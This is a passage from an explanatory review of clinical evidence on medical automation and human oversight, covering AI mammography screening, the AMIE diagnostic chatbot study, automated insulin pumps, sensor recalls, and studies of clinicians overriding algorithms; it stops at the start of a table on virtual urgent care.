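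Sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, rose from 73.8% (262 of 355) without AI to 80.5% (338 of 420) with it, and this time the difference was statistically significant. Most of the rise came from finding 76 more cancers at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 11. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. Many of the extra cancers must therefore have been ones that would have surfaced later or never. Catching the slow ones early may save lives, but two years of follow-up is too short to show how many. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

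In the British eye-tracking study, done in a laboratory, readers missed more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them. If the same thing happened in the Swedish trial, it did not outweigh the AI's benefits, because interval cancers did not clearly increase. The trial can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the risk scores, since the AI group had both.

In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every image. The result supports replacing one of two human readers in a programme with high standards and a narrow task. The trial did not measure how much the remaining reader contributes, and a second, similar reader probably adds less than the first.

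### An AI takes the history while a doctor watches

Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE has mostly been tested with actors playing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 real patients, each of whom used it by text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. AMIE asked about the problem and described possible diagnoses to raise with the doctor. The patient's own clinician then received the transcript and a summary, and saw the patient as planned.

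A second doctor watched each conversation live through a shared screen. This supervisor had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or somebody else
- the conversation with the AI was causing the patient significant distress
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in what the patient or AMIE had written
- the patient asked to stop.

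No supervisor stopped a conversation, but on three occasions a supervisor spoke to the patient about something in the chat. One asked further questions and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming. In the first two cases, the supervisor completed safety work that a clinician would want done before leaving a patient alone for several days. A report of "zero safety stops" is accurate but omits these contributions.

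One hundred conversations can't establish that dangerous ones are rare. When an event has not happened in n independent cases, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of its true rate at about 3/n, here 3%. At that upper limit, a clinic that held 50,000 such conversations a year would have 1,500 that needed stopping. The patients were also at relatively low risk, because clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Two people with excluded concerns still reached the chat because their bookings gave a different reason.

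AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, and its first suggestion was right for 56%. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses as similar in quality to the clinicians', and its treatment plans as similarly safe. They preferred the clinicians' plans for practicality and cost.

The comparison is hard to interpret because the two sides were not independent. Clinicians could read AMIE's transcript before the visit, though in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not managed to. If AMIE's list helped them, it raised their scores. AMIE's measured accuracy may also have benefited, because for 52 patients the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and a clinician who had read AMIE's list may have been more likely to agree with it. Clinicians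 also had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, which AMIE could not do.

The study supports the claim that an AI can take a usable history from an actual patient. Bean's participants had great difficulty giving ordinary chatbots this information, but AMIE was designed to ask for it. However, AMIE's treatment plans were kept in a research file, and neither patients nor clinicians saw them. No patient was treated on AMIE's decision, so the study could not measure harm from its decisions.

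### How many patients a rare harm requires

None of these trials had an AI diagnose and treat a group of patients with no clinician involved, so none measured how much harm that arrangement would cause or prevent. The insulin trial came closest, but it covered only one drug, used rules that a clinician had chosen, and was far too small to detect severe harm.

Size would be a problem for any trial that tried. In the Kenyan trial, 17 patients without the tool and 14 with it died or went to hospital within two weeks, or about 0.4% and 0.3%. Suppose that this difference is real. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the number of patients in each group would have to be about

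n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 comes from the choice of threshold and of an 80% chance. With 0.004 and 0.003, the bracket is about 0.00698 and the squared difference is 0.000001. That gives roughly 54,700 patients per group, or 109,000 in total. It agrees with the estimate of more than 100,000 that Agweyu and colleagues received when they considered extending their trial. They decided against it.

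A trial that randomises clinicians instead of patients needs an even larger sample, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results and each additional one adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their sample size by 1.5, which would bring the total here to about 164,000. At their enrolment rate, recruiting that many patients would have taken nearly four years, and OpenAI would have replaced the model several times in that period.

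The Kenyan researchers had planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is much easier to find. A trial needs about ten times as many patients to detect the same proportional change in an event that is ten times rarer. A missed case of meningitis in a general clinic is far rarer than a hospital admission. Trials are therefore least able to show whether keeping people involved prevents the rare, very serious errors that Vaccaro and colleagues give as a reason to do so.

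Larger trials are possible where a health service already collects the result. MASAI enrolled 106,000 women in about 20 months because they were already coming for mammograms in a national screening programme. Researchers can also study patients for whom serious events are more common, as Poller and colleagues did with people at risk of clots and bleeding. A trial of an AI that advised only patients with suspected sepsis would need far fewer patients than a trial of one that advised everybody with a fever, but its results would apply only to patients whom somebody had already recognised as possibly very ill.

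## Insulin pumps and other devices that act without approval

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to replace it for life. Too little insulin raises glucose, which can lead to ketoacidosis within a day or so and damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years. Too much can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure. For small children, a parent has traditionally managed this balance day and night. Automated insulin delivery leaves much of this work to an algorithm that changes the dose every few minutes without anyone's approval. In the Californian trial, by contrast, the smart speaker told adults with type 2 diabetes what dose to take, but they injected it themselves.

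### How the loop works

An automated system consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm, which runs on the pump or on a phone. Edris, Mohamad and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, describe a cycle that repeats all day:

1. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin and reports it every one to five minutes.
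2. The algorithm projects where glucose is heading over the next few hours.
3. If glucose is rising, the algorithm increases the background flow of insulin or gives a small extra dose. If glucose is falling, it reduces the flow or stops it.
4. The next readings show how glucose has responded, and the algorithm adjusts again.

The algorithm works towards a preset glucose target, and manufacturers cap how much insulin it can give by itself. Jendle, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, give 120 mg/dL as the usual target for the MiniMed 670G, which in 2016 became the first approved system of this kind. Frequent readings let the algorithm correct most small dosing mistakes before they do harm. But it can't remove insulin already under the skin, and ordinary insulin pumps can't raise glucose, so if a child has had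 too much insulin, somebody has to give the child sugar.

Edris and colleagues explain that almost all current systems are "hybrid" because the user still has to announce each meal and count its carbohydrates so that the pump can calculate a mealtime dose. Someone also has to answer alarms and replace the sensor and the infusion set, the small tube that carries insulin under the skin. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* lists the settings that people adjust, which differ between systems. The algorithms covered in that paper did not set the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio, which determines the dose for a given amount of food. A parent therefore keeps the input and execution roles but no longer approves each change in background insulin.

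### Trials in young children

*A Randomized Closed-loop Trial in Very Young Children with Type 1 Diabetes* (Ware, Allen and colleagues, 2022) studied 74 European children aged 2 to 7. Each child was due to spend 16 weeks with the algorithm switched on and 16 weeks with it off, in random order. The sensor, pump and phone app stayed the same, so the main difference was whether the algorithm or the family adjusted insulin between meals.

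*Trial of Hybrid Closed-Loop Control in Young Children with Type 1 Diabetes* (Wadwa, Reed and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 102 American children aged 2 to 5 either to use an automated insulin pump or to continue with their usual pump or injections for 13 weeks. Both groups had a glucose sensor.

| Result | Ware and colleagues: algorithm on | Algorithm off | Wadwa and colleagues: automated pump | Usual treatment |
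|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 71.6% | 62.9% | 69.3% | 55.9% |
| Time in range at night | 82% | 66% | 74% | 56% |
| Time in range by day | 66% | 61% | 67% | 56% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.9% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Episodes of severely low glucose | 1 (73 children) | 0 (74 children) | 2 (68 children) | 1 (34 children) |
| Ketoacidosis | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Automation kept the children's glucose in range for about two more hours a day in the European trial and about three in the American one, without a clear change in the time it was too low. In the European trial, about 76 of the roughly 125 extra minutes fell in the eight hours after midnight, when children rarely eat and parents are usually asleep. The pump in the American trial adjusts every five minutes, so a parent who had to approve each change would do so 96 times in those eight hours.

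As in the smart-speaker trial, the advantage may come from how often the algorithm acts rather than from better doses. Parents can't check every reading, so requiring their approval for each dose would lose much of the benefit, however good their judgement is.

Edris and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials with 888 children and found that glucose control consistently improved without children spending more time with low glucose. *Closed-loop therapy* cites records from more than 100,000 users of a newer pump, the MiniMed 780G, who averaged 72% of the day in range and 2% below it. Those records have no comparison group, but they suggest that results like those in the trials are achievable in ordinary life.

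The benefit depends on what the pump replaces. When Jendle and colleagues compared automated pumps with injections, participants whose glucose was already fairly well controlled spent 4.8 percentage points less of the day with glucose below range when using the pump. The trial included people aged 2 to 80, but all children under 7 went into the pump group, so it provides no randomised evidence about them. Several of its authors worked for the manufacturer.

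Time in range, like any measure of glucose control, is only an indirect sign of harm. Severe events were too rare in these trials to compare, and the trials were years too short to count cases of eye damage. Edris and colleagues mention one pilot trial that reported more typical brain development in children with automated pumps, which would matter a great deal if larger trials confirmed it.

#### Two children who came to harm

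Before the severe low in Ware and colleagues' trial, the child's parents had set the night-time target to 80 mg/dL without consulting the clinic. One night, the system sounded an alarm every five minutes for three hours. The parents acknowledged the alarms but did not treat the child, who had a seizure. Ware and colleagues concluded that the system had worked as intended.

The case is a good reason to limit how far parents can lower the target, but it doesn't justify removing parents. By then the pump could only withhold insulin, and the child needed someone to give sugar.

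A failed infusion set caused the case of ketoacidosis in Wadwa and colleagues' trial. Failed sets also explained most of the 51 reports of high glucose in the automated group. The comparison group, half the size, had eight such reports. Wadwa and colleagues suspect that much of this gap comes from how families reported problems, since children with the automated pump had less prolonged high glucose. An algorithm can respond to rising glucose by increasing the dose of insulin, but the insulin won't reach the child if the tube is blocked, and a two-year-old can't replace the infusion set.

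### A pump with almost nothing to adjust

The iLet pump leaves its user much less to decide. As Russell, Beck and Damiano (2022) describe it in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, the user enters only a body weight at the start. At meals, the user tells the pump whether this breakfast, lunch or dinner is usual, larger or smaller, without counting carbohydrates. The pump then gives about three quarters of the insulin it estimates the meal needs and adjusts the rest as glucose readings come in. Users cannot change a dose or add one. They can move the glucose target only 10 mg/dL up or down from 120, so the parents in the European trial could not have chosen 80 on this pump.

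The trial assigned 219 people aged 6 to 79 to the iLet and 107 to their usual treatment with a sensor. After 13 weeks, average HbA1c, a blood test that reflects glucose over the previous two or three months, had fallen from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% without it. Time in range was 11 percentage points higher with the iLet. HbA1c improved about as much in children as in adults.

Severe low blood sugar occurred at a rate of 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 without it. Over the 13 weeks, there were about ten episodes in the iLet group and three in the comparison group, which was half the size. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.

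The trial shows that people can do without carbohydrate counting and adjustable doses and still have better glucose control than before, but not that removing these features is better than keeping them. Only 30% of the comparison group used a hybrid pump, and the trial did not compare the iLet with hybrid pumps used by careful people. People with the iLet also needed more help, with 64 unscheduled visits compared with 12 in the other group, though some of that is to be expected with an unfamiliar device.

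### What people contribute at mealtimes

*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a trial that tested the value of more precise human input. The adolescents in the trial all used the MiniMed 780G, and either counted carbohydrates or chose one of three personalized, fixed meal sizes. Those who counted spent 80.3% of the day in range, compared with 73.5% for those who chose a size, a difference of more than an hour and a half a day. The more precise information clearly improved the algorithm's results, though both figures are good and some families would gladly give up the extra time in range to stop counting.

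Many young people don't provide that information reliably. *Impact of Missed and Late Meal Boluses on Glycemic Outcomes* (2024) followed 189 users of automated pumps, aged 6 to 21, in California and Copenhagen for a month. On average, participants missed or delayed 2.2 meal boluses (doses given all at once) a day. Each additional missed or late dose per day was associated with 9.7 percentage points less time in range, about as much as automation added in the European trial. After adjustment for age, sex and type of treatment, the quarter of participants with the fewest missed or late doses had a 75% chance of spending more than 70% of the day in range, compared with 1.4% for the quarter with the most.

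The study was observational, and families who miss doses may differ in other ways, such as how often they leave the sensor off or ignore alarms. Software identified the missed doses afterwards. If it identified them partly from rises in glucose, the association would be somewhat circular, because the same rises reduce time in range.

In *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes*, Royston, Ware and colleagues (2026) analysed records from 48 people who started an automated system soon after diagnosis, at ages 10 to 16. Over four years, mealtime doses fell from 5.5 to 3.7 a day, and from 58% to 34% of all insulin. The carbohydrates users entered fell by about a fifth, although growing teenagers presumably weren't eating less. The algorithm gave more background insulin to compensate, but time in range still dropped from 81% to 65%.

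Users' behaviour can't explain all of that decline. Most people still make some insulin in the first months after diagnosis, but their production fades. Puberty also makes the body respond less to insulin. Royston and colleagues had no food diaries, so they inferred the missed and undersized doses from the records.

When a user misses a mealtime dose, the pump is already working without that person's help, and in these two studies it did worse. Unless the user enters the meal, the algorithm can detect it only when glucose starts to rise, and insulin injected under the skin then takes time to work. Removing the user from this task would turn every mealtime dose into a missed one, unless faster insulin or some way of detecting meals made up for it. The evidence on meals therefore points to incomplete automation that still depends on unreliable users.

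### Who should adjust the settings

The evidence on settings is weaker and more mixed. *Therapy Settings Associated with Optimal Outcomes for t:slim X2 with Control-IQ Technology* analysed data from everyday users of a pump with many adjustable settings. Settings that delivered insulin more aggressively were associated with more time in range and slightly more low glucose. The correction factor, which determines how much insulin the pump gives to bring down a high reading, seemed to offer the best trade-off. If settings affect results, a clinician's choice of them can help or harm patients. But the users were not randomly assigned their settings, and clinicians may choose aggressive ones for patients who were already doing well.

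*A Comparison of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, by Pemberton, Collins and colleagues, divides the pumps used at a children's hospital in Birmingham, England, into those that update their own algorithms and those that families and clinicians have to adjust by hand. After a year, both kinds had increased time in range by 12 to 15%. Children with self-updating systems spent roughly an hour more each day (about 4 percentage points) in a tighter glucose range of 70 to 140 mg/dL. Their families could also start treatment remotely more often (93% against 52%), mainly because the pumps uploaded their own data.

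Two thirds of the children came from the most deprived category of households, and some had no computer for uploading data. Pemberton and colleagues think a confident team with engaged families might do better by adjusting a pump by hand, especially since a child's needs change quickly with growth and hormones. They think families with less time or support might do worse. This seems plausible, but the comparison did not test it. They also did not randomise the children, and the pumps differed in more than how they update. The lead author has received fees from companies that make this equipment.

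If they are right, the best arrangement depends on who is available to adjust the settings. A manufacturer could make self-updating the default and let experienced clinics change the settings within limits. That would protect most families from neglected settings while keeping whatever skilled teams can add. A hospital could test this by randomising children on the same pump model to self-updating or to regular adjustment by specialists.

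### When the sensor is wrong

An automated insulin pump doses according to its glucose sensor, so a faulty sensor can cause wrong doses for hours. In November 2025, Abbott announced that internal testing had found some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that could show glucose as lower than it was. About 3 million of the affected sensors had gone to users in the United States, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the recall its most serious classification, as the American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* (2026) reports.

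By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. All seven deaths happened outside the United States. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that about 60 of the more than 700 injuries reported at the time were in the United States. These reports do not prove that a wrong reading caused each injury or death, and they do not give a rate of harm per user.

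The FDA warns that people who get a false low reading may eat sugar they don't need, or skip or delay insulin, and their glucose then climbs. An automated pump would make a similar mistake by cutting back insulin. Some of Royston and colleagues' participants used a Libre 3 sensor with their pump, so the danger is real for automated systems. The FDA does not report in its notice how many of the injured people had automated pumps.

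A sensor that reads too high could be more dangerous for someone with an automated pump, because the algorithm would give insulin the person doesn't need. Abbott recalled some Libre 3 sensors for this fault in 2024. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024) lists severe low glucose, seizures and death among the possible consequences, though only two injuries had been reported.

Fast feedback does not correct a sensor error, because the feedback comes from the same sensor. If the sensor reads 60 when the true glucose level is 200, the algorithm will keep withholding insulin for as long as the readings stay wrong. A parent can notice that the child is thirsty and keeps asking for the toilet, which are signs of high glucose, and then do a finger-prick test. This is the strongest argument in this field for keeping a person who checks, since the parent can get evidence the algorithm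 doesn't have.

But the injuries also show the limits of that safeguard. According to the FDA, they arose from people's own treatment decisions, so a person decided on the insulin and trusted the sensor's reading. A parent can protect a child from this fault by measuring glucose another way, but the authority to override the pump doesn't help on its own. Manufacturers could build in some of the same protection, for instance by having the pump prompt for a finger-prick test when readings look implausible. Abbott's testing identified the fault behind the 2025 notice, which supports Gaube and colleagues' recommendation that somebody monitor a system across many cases.

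### Eye screening and defibrillators

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a person notices loss of sight, so patients need regular eye examinations. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that gives a screening result without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff photograph the back of each eye, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year. If the photographs are too poor to assess, it gives no result and the patient needs another examination.

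Risa Wolf and colleagues tested this kind of screening in a randomised trial called ACCESS (2024), which enrolled 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21. They offered 81 of them the automated examination during a visit to their diabetes clinic, and gave the other 83 a referral to an eye specialist and education about why eye examinations matter. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the second.

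The gap is very large, but it mostly reflects convenience. A clinic could take the same photographs and send them to a human reader elsewhere, which would also save the family a trip, though they would have to wait for the answer. Completing an examination also doesn't show that a patient's sight benefited, and the trial did not track participants' sight. The software found possible disease in 25 people, 16 of whom saw a specialist. Nobody acted on the other nine warnings, accurate or not, and improving the software would not change that.

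To use a public defibrillator, a bystander sticks two pads to the chest of someone who has collapsed, and the device analyses the heart's rhythm. If a shock could help, most models tell the bystander to press a button, while some deliver the shock automatically. If the device does not find a suitable rhythm, pressing the button does nothing. The bystander can therefore refuse to give a recommended shock but can't give one that the device has ruled out. Most bystanders cannot read a heart tracing, so they would be guessing if they insisted on a shock.

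In the Public Access Defibrillation Trial, published in 2004, volunteers in places such as shopping centres and apartment buildings learned either resuscitation alone or resuscitation with a defibrillator. Thirty people survived to leave hospital in the places with defibrillators and 15 in the others. The trial tested adding the device and did not compare it with an expert reading each rhythm, who would usually be unavailable in a shopping centre.

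### What the successful devices share

These devices do very different jobs, but their designers faced fewer unknowns than somebody building a general medical adviser.

| Condition | Automated insulin delivery | Eye screening | Public defibrillator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured target | Glucose near a set level | Signs of disease in a photograph | A rhythm that a shock can treat |
| Feedback | Within minutes | At the next examination | At the next rhythm check, minutes later |
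| Bounded action | Small dose changes, up to a cap | Refer, or test again in a year | Shock or no shock |
| Fallback | Background insulin, then injections | An examination by a specialist | Chest compressions until help arrives |

If eye-screening software wrongly clears a patient, nobody may find out for a year or more. Screening can tolerate this delay because the disease usually develops slowly and the software doesn't treat anyone. Quick correction matters more for a device that gives a drug.

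An insulin pump's fallback has to work without the sensor. Russell and colleagues explain that when readings stop, the iLet continues with the background insulin pattern it has learned and accepts results from finger-prick tests. This protects the user if the sensor stops sending readings, but not if it keeps sending wrong ones, because wrong readings don't trigger the switch to the fallback.

All three fallbacks also need a person nearby to inject insulin, keep an appointment or give chest compressions. A chatbot that advises a parent about a feverish child also depends on a person nearby, but it has much less information because no sensor measures how ill the child is. The possible actions range from rest to calling an ambulance, and wrong reassurance may seem right until the child gets worse.

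## Records of clinicians overriding algorithms in routine care

Trials are usually too small to show whether a clinician's check prevents rare, serious harm, but hospital records cover far more patients. When a doctor dismisses a drug warning or departs from a recommended dose, the computer usually records this, and the same record may show whether the patient later had a stroke. It therefore seems possible to count how often the clinicians were right.

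### Why a simple count misleads

Suppose an algorithm recommends a drug for 1,000 patients. Doctors give it to 900 of them, and 5% of those die. The doctors withhold it from the other 100, who are frail, and 20% of those die. If 25% of the frail patients would have died on the drug, the overrides saved five lives. But a hospital that compared the two death rates would conclude that overriding the algorithm quadruples the risk of death.

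Comparing patients whose doctors overrode the algorithm with patients whose doctors followed it is misleading, partly because doctors override in unusual patients, whose risks differ whatever the doctor does. The comparison also lacks the most important number, the 25%, because nobody sees how a patient would have done under the other choice. Researchers can adjust for age and diagnosis, but only if somebody recorded them. A doctor who withheld the drug after watching a patient struggle to get out of a chair may not have written that down, which can make a good override look arbitrary.

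The bias can also favour the doctors. If they mostly skip a recommended scan for people who look well, those people will tend to do well afterwards, and skipping scans will look safer than it is.

Researchers have tried several ways around these problems, such as comparing whole clinics, using chance differences between shifts, applying results from randomised trials and asking experts to judge each decision, but all of them depend on assumptions. In some of the studies, clinicians had not seen an algorithm's recommendation, so the results measure how far their decisions differ from an algorithm's, which is not quite the same as how well they override one.

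### Clinics that followed a warfarin rule

RE-LY was an international trial of blood thinners for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes. Its organisers gave clinics a simple rule for adjusting warfarin. The clinic should leave the dose alone if the patient's INR was in the target range, and change the weekly dose by 10% to 15% if it was not.

Van Spall and colleagues (2012), in *Variation in warfarin dose adjustment practice*, checked how often doses matched this rule for 6,022 patients at 912 centres in 44 countries. For every 10% increase in a centre's share of matching doses, its patients' time in the target range was about 6% higher, and their combined rate of stroke, clots elsewhere in the body and major bleeding was 8% lower (interval 0% to 15%). On that estimate, a centre that matched the rule for 90% of doses would have about 22%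 fewer of these events than one that matched it for 60%. The combined measure did not include death.

Comparing centres reduces the problem of unusual patients, because any one patient has less effect on a centre's general habits than on a single dose. Van Spall and colleagues also adjusted for the characteristics of patients, centres and countries. But a centre that doses consistently may also be better at other things, such as phoning patients who miss a blood test, and researchers can't fully separate these effects using the records.

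Causation could also run partly in the other direction. A clinic with stable patients will find the rule easier to follow, because the rule requires no dose change when a patient's INR is in range. If a patient's INR is low because they keep forgetting pills, the rule calls for a higher dose, but a sensible clinician who knows about the forgotten pills may leave the dose alone and talk to the patient instead. That clinician would be counted as departing from the rule, and the patient would still spend little time in range.

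Differences in how closely doses matched the rule accounted for 87% of the variation between centres in time in range. Such a strong relationship suggests that dosing habits matter, but some of it may arise because following the rule overlaps with having stable patients. Van Spall and colleagues could not tell whether clinicians had used the rule or reached the same doses by themselves. The finding is more credible because it agrees with Poller and colleagues' randomised trial of computer dosing, which did not depend on clinics' choices.

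### Whom to test for a heart attack

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer trained a program to predict which emergency patients were having a heart attack. They then looked for patients with a low predicted risk whom physicians had tested, and patients with a high predicted risk whom physicians had not tested. The physicians had not seen the predictions.

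They found that physicians tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and who gained nothing from the tests. The physicians also failed to test patients predictably at high risk, some of whom later had serious heart problems or died.

The evidence for over-testing is more direct because it comes from test results. If physicians had good private reasons to test patients whom the program rated low-risk, more of those tests should have come back positive. For untested patients, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened later instead. But a later heart attack doesn't prove that the physician was wrong not to test. The patient may have refused the test or been too ill with something else to benefit from treatment.

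To deal with this, they compared emergency department shifts on which doctors tested more patients with shifts on which they tested fewer. Patients do not choose their shift, so those who arrive during a high-testing shift should resemble those who arrive during a low-testing one. If high-risk patients do better after arriving on a high-testing shift, the additional tests probably helped them, and good reasons known only to the doctor cannot explain all the missed tests. The comparison supported both of their findings, but it assumes that care on high-testing shifts isn't also better in other ways.

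According to Mullainathan and Obermeyer, the physicians used too simple a model of risk and gave too much weight to symptoms that people associate with heart attacks, such as chest pain. A hospital that told physicians to order fewer tests would therefore risk losing useful tests along with useless ones, and would do better to change which patients get tested.

This is strong evidence that an algorithm could improve on physicians' choice of whom to test. It doesn't show how physicians would have used the predictions if they had received them. The radiologists in Agarwal and Rajpurkar's experiment received good predictions and on average did no better than without them.

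### Two answers about the same guideline

The economist Jason Abaluck and his colleagues studied a simpler algorithm that physicians knew about, and later nearly reversed their conclusion.

The algorithm, a score called CHADS2, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation. The patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, age 75 or over and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke. Guidelines based on the score recommend blood thinners for patients with higher scores, despite the risk of bleeding.

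Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, examined how nearly 5,800 physicians in the US veterans' health service treated about 113,000 newly diagnosed patients. They took the first mention of a risk score in each physician's notes as the point when that physician became aware of it. Before that, physicians treated about half of their patients, almost regardless of score. Afterwards, prescriptions fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-risk patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-risk ones. Physicians who knew about the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

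To find out whether these departures were justified, the researchers estimated what the drug would have done for each patient. They applied a machine-learning program to data from eight randomised trials of anticoagulation to predict how much warfarin would reduce the risk of stroke for patients with different characteristics. The predicted reduction ranged from about 4 percentage points for patients near the bottom of the distribution to 10 points for those near the top.

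Physicians' decisions hardly followed these differences. In the researchers' model, physicians chose patients about as well as a random rule. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 18% more strokes for each bleed caused. A guideline that used everything the program had learned would have raised this gain to 24%, while making every physician aware of the existing score would have produced a gain of only about 1%.

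These figures depended on the assumptions that the trial results applied to the veterans and that physicians were not basing their choices on something important that the trial data left out. Abaluck and colleagues tested the second assumption by adding records of patients' risk of falling, risk of bleeding and likelihood of taking their medicine. These factors explained little of physicians' choices.

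#### When the harm is uncertain

The trials provided enough data to estimate how warfarin's benefit varied between patients, but not how its harm varied. In *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, a revised version of the work, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) reported that patients in the trials' comparison groups had bled at a rate of about 2.7%, while the veterans' predicted rate without treatment was 5%. The veterans with the most to gain in stroke prevention also tended to have the highest risk of bleeding.

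The researchers calculated the results twice, first assuming that the extra bleeding caused by the drug is unrelated to how much the patient benefits, then assuming that it is proportional to the patient's existing bleeding risk. Two hypothetical patients illustrate why the choice of assumption matters.

| Per 100 patients of each type | Older, frailer type | Younger, fitter type |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes prevented by the drug | 8 | 4 |
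| Bleeds without the drug | 10 | 2 |
| Extra bleeds, if the drug harms everyone equally | 6 | 6 |
| Extra bleeds, if the drug doubles existing risk | 10 | 2 |

If a bleed is as bad as a stroke, a doctor who assumes the drug adds the same bleeding risk for every patient should treat only the frailer patients, while one who assumes it doubles each patient's existing bleeding risk should treat only the fitter ones. A score that measures only stroke risk would rank the frailer patients first under both assumptions. A doctor who withholds the drug from them is therefore making a mistake under the first assumption and correcting the guideline under the second.

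In the researchers' simulations, no physicians outperformed the CHADS2 score if harm was unrelated to benefit, but more than 90% did if harm was proportional to existing risk. Under the second assumption, following the score strictly could be worse than choosing patients at random. The physicians seemed to weigh the risk of bleeding, which the score leaves out, against the benefit.

David Chan's summary of *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* adds that ranking patients by how likely physicians as a group would be to treat them worked better than strictly following existing guidelines. But a new guideline, designed to limit the harm whichever assumption is true, might significantly improve on what physicians do now, so the revised work isn't a general defence of physicians' judgement. It shows that an override can look like an error simply because researchers have measured one side of a trade-off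 better than the other. Researchers cannot tell from the veterans' records alone which assumption is right.

### Drug alerts

Prescribing software warns clinicians about such things as allergies, high doses and drugs that interact. They dismiss most of these warnings. Dean Sittig, a specialist in medical computing at UT Health in Houston, says that the override rate for most decision support is over 90%, as Kusterbeck (2023) reports in *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?*

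This is much higher than the override rates in most of the experiments with diagnostic AI, but it is less alarming than it sounds, because designers set these systems to avoid missing anything and they therefore produce many false alarms. Sittig describes a cream that sets off a warning about an interaction with a tablet, even though the interaction only matters when the patient swallows both drugs. The software may also warn about a medicine that the patient stopped taking months ago. David Bates, a professor of medicine at Harvard, mentions a recommendation to give a pregnancy test to a woman who has had a hysterectomy. In each case the clinician knows, or can easily find out, something that the software does not take into account.

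The override rate alone can't show whether clinicians dismiss the right alerts. Suppose 60 out of 1,000 alerts matter and clinicians dismiss 920, an override rate of 92%. If they choose well, all 60 could be among the 80 they accept. If they click without reading and accept 8% of important and unimportant alerts alike, they will act on about five important alerts and dismiss the other 55.

Somebody has to review the individual decisions to tell these apart. Adrian Wong and colleagues did this in a 2018 study of about 2,450 overridden drug alerts in intensive care, and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. On these figures, the inappropriate overrides were fewer than a fifth of the total but accounted for more than half of the actual and potential harm.

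Accepting the alerts might not have prevented all of that harm, because patients whose alerts deserved attention were presumably already at greater risk, and the reviewers' criteria may have missed some good reasons for an override. If prescribing software enforced every alert without clinician review, it would block or change many suitable prescriptions. The clinicians prevented this, but they also let through a smaller number of dangerous prescriptions that the software had correctly identified.

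Sittig also says that a computer's recommendation can be completely wrong, whereas people are often close to the right answer even when they are mistaken. Kusterbeck's article gives no figures for this, and the vignette studies include many human errors that were not close.

The obvious remedy is fewer and better alerts, so that clinicians have a reason to read them. Bates also advises clinicians to record why they overrode a recommendation, as legal protection. These records would help researchers too, since a stated reason such as "previous hysterectomy" lets a reviewer distinguish overrides based on information the algorithm lacked from careless ones.

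### Advice in virtual urgent care

The 461 visits that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cited in their reply to Wachter come from *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025). The visits took place at an online urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system, with software from the company K Health. The study compared what the software recommended before each visit with what the physician decided.

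Patients first answered about 25 questions in a structured chat, which took around five minutes. The software combined the answers with their medical records and, if it was confident enough, suggested a diagnosis and treatment. The patient then saw a physician by video. Reviewing the study, Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, traces how the researchers arrived at their sample:

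- Of 1,023 visits, they selected 733 for common problems, such as respiratory and urinary symptoms.
- They left out 94 with incomplete records.
- In 133 of the remaining 639 visits (21%), the software was not confident enough to give an answer.
- In another 45, the clinician was not a physician, which left 461.

The AI and the physician agreed completely in 262 visits (57%). Expert physicians then rated both sets of recommendations in all 199 visits with a disagreement and in some of the others.

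| Rating | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
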